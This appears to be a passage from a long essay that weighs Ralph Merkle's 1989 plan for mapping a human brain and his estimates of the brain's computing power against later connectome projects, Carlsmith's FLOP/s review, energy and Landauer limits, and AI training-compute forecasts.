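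Merkle's estimate for storing the brain's structure was close to the roadmap's. In 1989 he allowed about 100 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, which gives 10^17 bits, or 12,500 terabytes. That is a hundred million times the estimate for memory he published in 1988.

### The 1989 plan for mapping a brain

This larger figure comes from *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (Merkle 1989), a technical report for Xerox. Merkle had told Donaldson that engineers could, at worst, image a brain and copy its pieces without understanding the whole. The report describes how they might do the imaging, and in the abstract, he forecasts that a complete analysis of the connections in a structure as large as the human brain "is only a few decades away".

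Merkle proposed to cut the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a micron thick, and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 0.1 micron across, so he wanted to resolve details a tenth of that size, 10 nanometres. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains 1.3 × 10^21 cubes of that width. Each slice is 100 cubes thick, so the microscopes would have to view it from about 300 angles, and a computer would reconstruct the interior as a hospital CAT scanner does. Programs would then trace the neurons and reduce them to "stick figures" showing their branches, types and synapses.

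Merkle calculated the number of microscopes from the number of electrons needed to image the brain. Measuring a cube's density to one part in 128 takes about 128², or 16,000, electrons, and the extra viewing angles triple that. The whole brain then needs about 6 × 10^25 electrons. Delivering them in three years takes a total current of 0.1 amperes, which would require 1,000 microscopes running at the highest current then available. At $500,000 each, the microscopes would cost half of his $1 billion budget.

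At 1989 prices, the computing would have cost $340 billion, far beyond that budget. Merkle assumed 10,000 operations for each cube, about 1,000 to reconstruct the image and the rest to recognise what was in it. The figure for recognition was a guess, since nobody had written the software. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold every decade, which would reduce the cost to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. To finish in three years, the computers would need to perform about 1.4 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly 70 times his estimate for the brain itself.

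Merkle ended his report with a list of 20 assumptions, including slices ten times wider than anyone had made and microscope stages nobody had designed. Sandberg and Bostrom praised the list as a good example of "falsifiable design", which means stating a proposed technology's assumptions so that others can test them. They considered the report the first attempt at a careful analysis of brain emulation. However, it covers only the mapping. Merkle dealt briefly with how to learn what each neuron does, and he hoped chemical stains would reveal much of it.

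### The forecast after 37 years

Nobody has mapped a human brain, or even a mouse's. The largest finished maps are of fruit flies. Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners mapped a male fly's central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The map includes 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000 neurons*. A human brain has about half a million times as many. Even for a fruit fly map, one laboratory took 21 million pictures, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

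Merkle's first target was much smaller, a cube of brain tissue 100 microns on a side, which he thought computers might analyse without human help in about a decade. Researchers have since imaged and traced a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, a thousand times that volume. But people are still correcting the tracing by hand (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*), so the work is not automatic in Merkle's sense.

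Some of Merkle's physical estimates have lasted well. Researchers mapping brains still work at a resolution of about 10 nanometres. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a map of the mouse brain would take up about 500 petabytes. A human brain would take about a thousand times as much, which is within about a factor of two of the raw data Merkle expected. He was more optimistic about imaging speed. Wellcome's plan uses 20 electron microscopes for five years, which at the same scale comes to 100,000 microscope-years for a human brain, compared with the 3,000 Merkle allowed.

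Merkle's largest error was about software. He budgeted nothing for people to check the computer's work because he thought programs were already close to tracing neurons fully automatically. Wellcome put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million and the cost of human checking at $7 billion to $21 billion. A neuron's branches can touch thousands of other cells, and tracing programs sometimes break one neuron into pieces or join two together. Correcting the tracing of a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours.

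According to Schons, an AI tracing program that Google released after the Wellcome study cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. On Wellcome's figures, the remaining cost would be roughly $90 million to $260 million. Researchers can also expand brain tissue so that its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and label each neuron with a distinct combination of coloured proteins. Schons thinks these methods could produce a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay the estimate for a first map is in the low hundreds of millions.

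Schons multiplies the mouse cost by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for a first human map, even with the checking almost fully automated. That is a hundred times Merkle's budget, or somewhat less after inflation. Merkle's timetable was for a well-funded project, though, and nobody started one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But if Schons is right, $1 billion would not have been enough by 2009 and is not enough now. The main American programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. Merkle's forecast was too early on any ordinary reading of "a few decades".

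### From map to working model

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the most likely obstacles to large-scale simulations to be computing power and money for scanning facilities. Schons estimates that running a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. This agrees well with the roadmap's level 4 estimate, especially once its arithmetic is corrected. The simulation would also need some 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so a budget of $1 million would leave $50 for each. Prices have not fallen that far, and the earlier of the roadmap's two dates for level 4, 2019, has passed. The later date, 2042, could still be met.

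Raw speed is no longer the main hardware problem, though. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, but the simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed, mainly because the processors had to wait for messages from one another. Merkle's energy estimate did concern signal traffic, but an estimate in operations per second doesn't indicate how fast a computer has to move data between its processors.

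The Fudan model was also far from a copy of anyone's brain. The researchers inferred its wiring from an MRI scan much too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A group at Berkeley built a more faithful model of the fruit fly brain from the actual wiring of about 140,000 neurons. When they sent simulated sugar signals to the taste cells, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies. However, they had to silence most of the virtual brain to get the feeding response, and the model cannot fly or learn.

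These models mostly lack data on how individual neurons behave. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but the strength of a synapse and how readily a neuron fires also depend on molecules that electron microscopes barely reveal. Researchers can fill in some of this data by recording living neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet recorded every impulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, even a worm with about 300. They call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. Merkle had been counting on stains for this, and he listed them among his untested assumptions.

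Schons thinks a convincing human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, though it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The earlier date agrees with the roadmap's "before mid-century", but it assumes an easier goal. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains rather than reproduce a particular person, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom started from the idea of copying one person's brain.

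## How later research judged the figures

Merkle thought his energy estimate was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Neuroscientists have since measured how often neurons fire and how the brain divides its energy, and both measurements point to less impulse traffic than he assumed. His upper limit is still about right, partly because two errors in it roughly cancel.

### Firing rates and energy budgets

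When Merkle counted synapses, he assumed that each receives about 10 impulses per second. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence on this rate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 impulses per second. Even these rates may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

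Carlsmith gives more weight to calculations based on energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 impulses per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a looser limit of 3.1. Merkle checked his argument that energy restricts impulse traffic with a rate of 10 impulses per second, which is well above both limits, so the argument is evidence against the rate he used.

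Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 impulse per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synapse operations per second. Merkle's estimate from counting synapses, 10^16 operations per second, is ten times the top of that range. His estimate from the brain's energy use, 2 × 10^15, is only twice the top, which is reasonable for an upper limit.

Sandberg compared the energy estimate with a calculation he had heard at a seminar by the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Meier assumed 10^11 neurons, each firing once a second and using 10^-10 joules per impulse, for a total of 10 watts. He added another 10 watts for 10^15 synapses, each receiving one signal a second and using 10^-14 joules per signal. The total matches the brain's consumption of about 20 watts. The calculation implies 10^15 synapse operations per second, half of Merkle's figure.

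Meier counted synapses directly, so he did not need Merkle's guess that a signal passes one synapse per millimetre. Their results were still close, apparently because two errors in Merkle's estimate partly offset each other. At Merkle's figure of 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre, Meier's 10^-10 joules would carry an impulse along 20 metres of fibre, probably much more than a typical axon has, even with all its branches. Merkle's energy figure therefore looks too low for an average fibre, which raises his upper limit. But Meier's numbers also give each neuron 10,000 synapses, which on a shorter axon means more than one per millimetre. Merkle's guess of one per millimetre would then be too low as well, which lowers his limit.

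The energy an impulse uses is itself uncertain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reports Lennie's figure as 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, more than twice the 10^9 in Sandberg's account. The group has little confidence in the figure because Lennie scaled it up from rat brains. Sandberg also gives a figure of 5 nanojoules per centimetre for fibres without myelin, 100,000 times Merkle's figure for fibres with it. This can hardly be typical, since the energy Meier gives for a whole impulse would then carry it only a fifth of a millimetre.

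Merkle's allowance of 10 watts for useful work was probably generous too. In the energy budget Sandberg cites, impulses take about 13 per cent of the brain's energy, while keeping cells charged at rest takes 38 per cent. Thirteen per cent of Merkle's 25 watts is 3.25 watts, which would cut his ceiling to about 6.5 × 10^14 Ranvier ops per second. Published budgets give fairly similar shares for impulses but differ on synapses, which Merkle left out. The budget Sandberg cites gives about 1 per cent in total for moving calcium and for releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Another budget, in Carlsmith's notes, gives 44 per cent of the cortex's energy for all synaptic processes.

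### Carlsmith's four methods

These measurements concern the signals sent within the brain. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods.

| Method | Basis | Estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 1 to 100 FLOPs for each impulse reaching a synapse | 10^13 to 10^17 |
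| Functional | Moravec's retina calculation, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | neural network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | image-recognition programs compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | minimum energy for erasing information | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | how fast the brain moves information | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

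Carlsmith took the mechanistic method most seriously. In the simplest version of this method, an impulse reaching a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. The higher estimates allow for learning and for processing in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's signals.

In his review of earlier work, Carlsmith lists Merkle's synapse count under this method and his retina scale-up under the functional method, and puts the energy estimate in a note. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) is less careful. It gives Merkle's range as 10^12 to 10^15 logical operations per second and traces it to von Neumann's estimates of neural density and firing rates. Merkle's range was ten times higher at both ends, and his article on speed does not cite von Neumann.

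The retina now looks like a weaker guide to the brain's computing power than it did in 1989. Besides detecting edges and motion, it anticipates movement, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. Merkle estimated that the whole retina performs the equivalent of about 10^10 additions per second. Neural networks that predict the output of its cells would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the whole retina. Carlsmith gives these networks little weight, because they are built to predict the cells' impulses closely and may be much larger than necessary. Still, the estimates differ at least a thousandfold for one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, which makes the retina a poor basis for scaling up to the rest.

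Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. He also gave rough odds for a narrower question, the speed needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse:

- 15 per cent for less than 10^13
- 30 per cent for 10^13 to 10^15
- 30 per cent for 10^15 to 10^17
- 20 per cent for 10^17 to 10^21
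- 5 per cent for more than 10^21

Merkle's published range, 10^13 to 10^16, covers the second band and half the orders of magnitude in the third. On these odds, it had a 30 to 60 per cent chance of containing the answer.

This is only modest support for Merkle. Carlsmith pointed out that estimates based on counting impulses at synapses all depend on the same approach, so their agreement is little evidence that the approach is right. He gave the example of the V100, a chip used for AI. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might count its 2 × 10^10 transistors, assume each performs one operation per clock cycle, and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14. Counting synapses might overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way, especially if groups of neurons do redundant work. One study found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local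 networks of thousands of neurons.

### Why a ceiling on impulses is not a ceiling on FLOP/s

Carlsmith's limit method resembles Merkle's energy estimate, since both divide the brain's power by the energy of a basic step. The steps are very different, though. Merkle used the cost of moving an impulse one millimetre along a particular kind of fibre. Carlsmith used a principle of the physicist Rolf Landauer (not Thomas Landauer, who measured memory), which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information by any physical means:

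E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain using 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg's version gives 1.6 × 10^22 because he used a smaller value for the minimum energy.

A Ranvier op uses more than a million times the minimum energy that Landauer's limit sets for erasing a bit. Merkle's ceiling is therefore much lower than the one Landauer's limit implies, but it covers only signals that travel as impulses. If neurons do important computing in their dendrites or through chemical reactions, his method misses it. Landauer's limit would still restrict how many bits those processes could erase.

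Neither ceiling converts directly into FLOP/s. If a computer needs one addition to imitate each impulse that reaches a synapse, Merkle's 2 × 10^15 becomes 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But the computer must also work out when each neuron fires, possibly every millisecond, whether or not an impulse arrives. Sandberg cites a simple neuron model that takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. A more detailed model, which tracks electrical currents through the cell membrane, takes 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. The energy the brain spends on impulses does not determine which model is adequate.

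The communication method gives a higher figure from a similar rate of impulses. One version counts each impulse reaching a synapse as one step in a search through a network, a test engineers use to compare supercomputers. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step they could take per second. At that ratio, Merkle's ceiling would correspond to about 10^18 FLOP/s, 500 times his own number. The gap shows how much the estimate depends on the conversion, though the ratio may not apply to brains at all, and Carlsmith put little weight on it.

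Counting the brain's impulses can also overstate how much computing a task needs. Sandberg noted that a computer quickly sorts a list of a thousand items that would take a person an hour. The person's brain uses a great many impulses to sort the list, and if a program imitated them all, nearly all of its computation would be unnecessary.

An estimate based on Landauer's limit also needs an assumption about how much computing accompanies each erased bit. In theory, a machine can calculate without erasing anything, for example by keeping enough of the input to run each step backwards. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist, doubted that the brain comes close to computing this way. To dodge a rock, it has to reduce the light from trillions of photons to a choice between left and right, which discards a lot of information. Riedel thought it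 very unlikely that a computer needs more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases.

The brain's physical inefficiency supports the same conclusion. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert distinguishes Landauer's minimum from the extra energy that any real process loses irreversibly. The brain's losses appear to be very large, since a single impulse in the cortex dissipates tens of billions of times the minimum. Carlsmith found this inefficiency more persuasive than the limit itself. His judgment that 10^21 FLOP/s is probably enough therefore rests largely on what biologists know about the brain's mechanisms, as Merkle's estimate did.

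### Memory against synapses and behaviour

A 2015 study cited in Carlsmith's survey found that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, while other estimates range from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would hold roughly 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits. That is about 500,000 to 5 million times the 10^9 bits that Merkle took from Thomas Landauer as an estimate of human memory. Even at a quarter of a bit each, 10^14 synapses would hold 25,000 times Landauer's figure.

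This weakens Merkle's inference that a machine with human skills would need little more memory hardware than existed in 1988. It does not refute the 10^9 figure, because Landauer measured what people could show they remembered. On these numbers the brain has at least 100,000 synapses for every bit of demonstrated memory. Some of that capacity must hold skills and perceptual abilities that Landauer's tests did not cover, and some may be redundancy that an engineer could leave out, but nobody knows the proportions.

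Recent work on behaviour gives more support to Landauer. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister surveyed tasks including typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people process information at about 10 bits per second in all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that, in typing, this rate counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it, because only the choice of key changes the text.

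Landauer's experiments found that people retained 1 to 3 bits per second, well below this rate of 10 bits per second. A person who kept everything at the higher rate for 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds would store 1.5 × 10^10 bits, or about two gigabytes. Smith's corrected version of Landauer's estimate, about 10^10 bits, is just under that. The comparison has the same weakness as the original tests, because it counts only information that affects the task at hand, and a person may store a great deal that never does. But 10^9 bits still looks right to within about a factor of ten as an estimate of what people demonstrably learn.

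### From running speed to training compute

Hardware prices passed Merkle's figures some time ago. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, priced several brain estimates at the cost of computing that year, about $10^-13 for one FLOP/s sustained for an hour. For Moravec's 100 million MIPS she first needed a conversion, which she took from the 2008 roadmap:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89,

where MFLOPS are millions of FLOP/s. This gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or $3 an hour. Kurzweil's 10^16 came to $1,000 an hour. If one of Merkle's operations equals one FLOP, his range would have cost $1 to $1,000 an hour, and his energy estimate $200.

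Grace expected the price of computing to fall tenfold every four years. On that trend, hardware matching even the top of Merkle's range would have cost $100 an hour by 2019, about as much as a well-paid professional. Using Moravec's estimate for the brain, she arrived at a date more than a decade earlier than his, because she thought somebody would build a human-level AI by the time it cost about $1 million, while he assumed the machine would have to cost $1,000. If the date passed without human-level AI, she noted, forecasters could reject the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important, but not the idea that it matters a good deal.

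By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a V100 GPU costing about $10,000 ran at ten times the bottom of Merkle's range, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, ran at 40 times the top. Neither could do what a person does, because nobody had suitable software for them.

AI developers now create software by training it, which means running a program on many examples and adjusting it as it goes. The total computation this takes, called training compute, can far exceed what the finished program needs. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on about five million games, far more than any person could play.

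His colleague Ajeya Cotra focused on training in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, which combined estimates of the brain's FLOP/s with other assumptions to study when it would become feasible to train different kinds of AI system. The brain figure no longer gives a date by itself, but it still affects the result, because a larger program needs more computation each time it runs and training runs it many times.

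Such a forecast also needs an estimate of how much training an AI system requires. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^24 FLOPs in its first 30 years. Fugaku could do that much in about a month. If a computer could learn as efficiently as a child, the hardware was ready by 2020. If it needed a thousand times as much experience, Fugaku would take about 80 years. Merkle's range also changes the total by a factor of a thousand, from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOPs. Researchers can narrow that range by studying the brain, but they have to build AI systems to find out how much training they need.

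A more basic objection to such forecasts is that AI need not work as the brain does. Sandberg called the brain's computing requirements merely a proof that systems this effective exist, and thought other systems might do the same mental tasks with far less computation. Carlsmith suggested that superintelligent aliens might match human abilities using only today's computers, but that this possibility is little help in predicting when human engineers will do so. He thought the most useful number for forecasting would be the FLOP/s that the first human-level systems use, and brain measurements provide only indirect evidence of that.

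AI has advanced quickly since then. In 2020, one of Carlsmith's examples of a task humans can do was reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code to solve it within an hour. By late 2026, AI systems often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates in the 2020s look much more plausible now than they did in 2015. But this is weak evidence for their estimates of the brain's computing power, because they expected a $1,000 machine to be enough, whereas by 2020 training one leading system could already take a month and cost $100 million.

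Forecasters can now measure AI's progress directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. That estimate could be wrong too, but forecasters can check it against the company's next few months of work.
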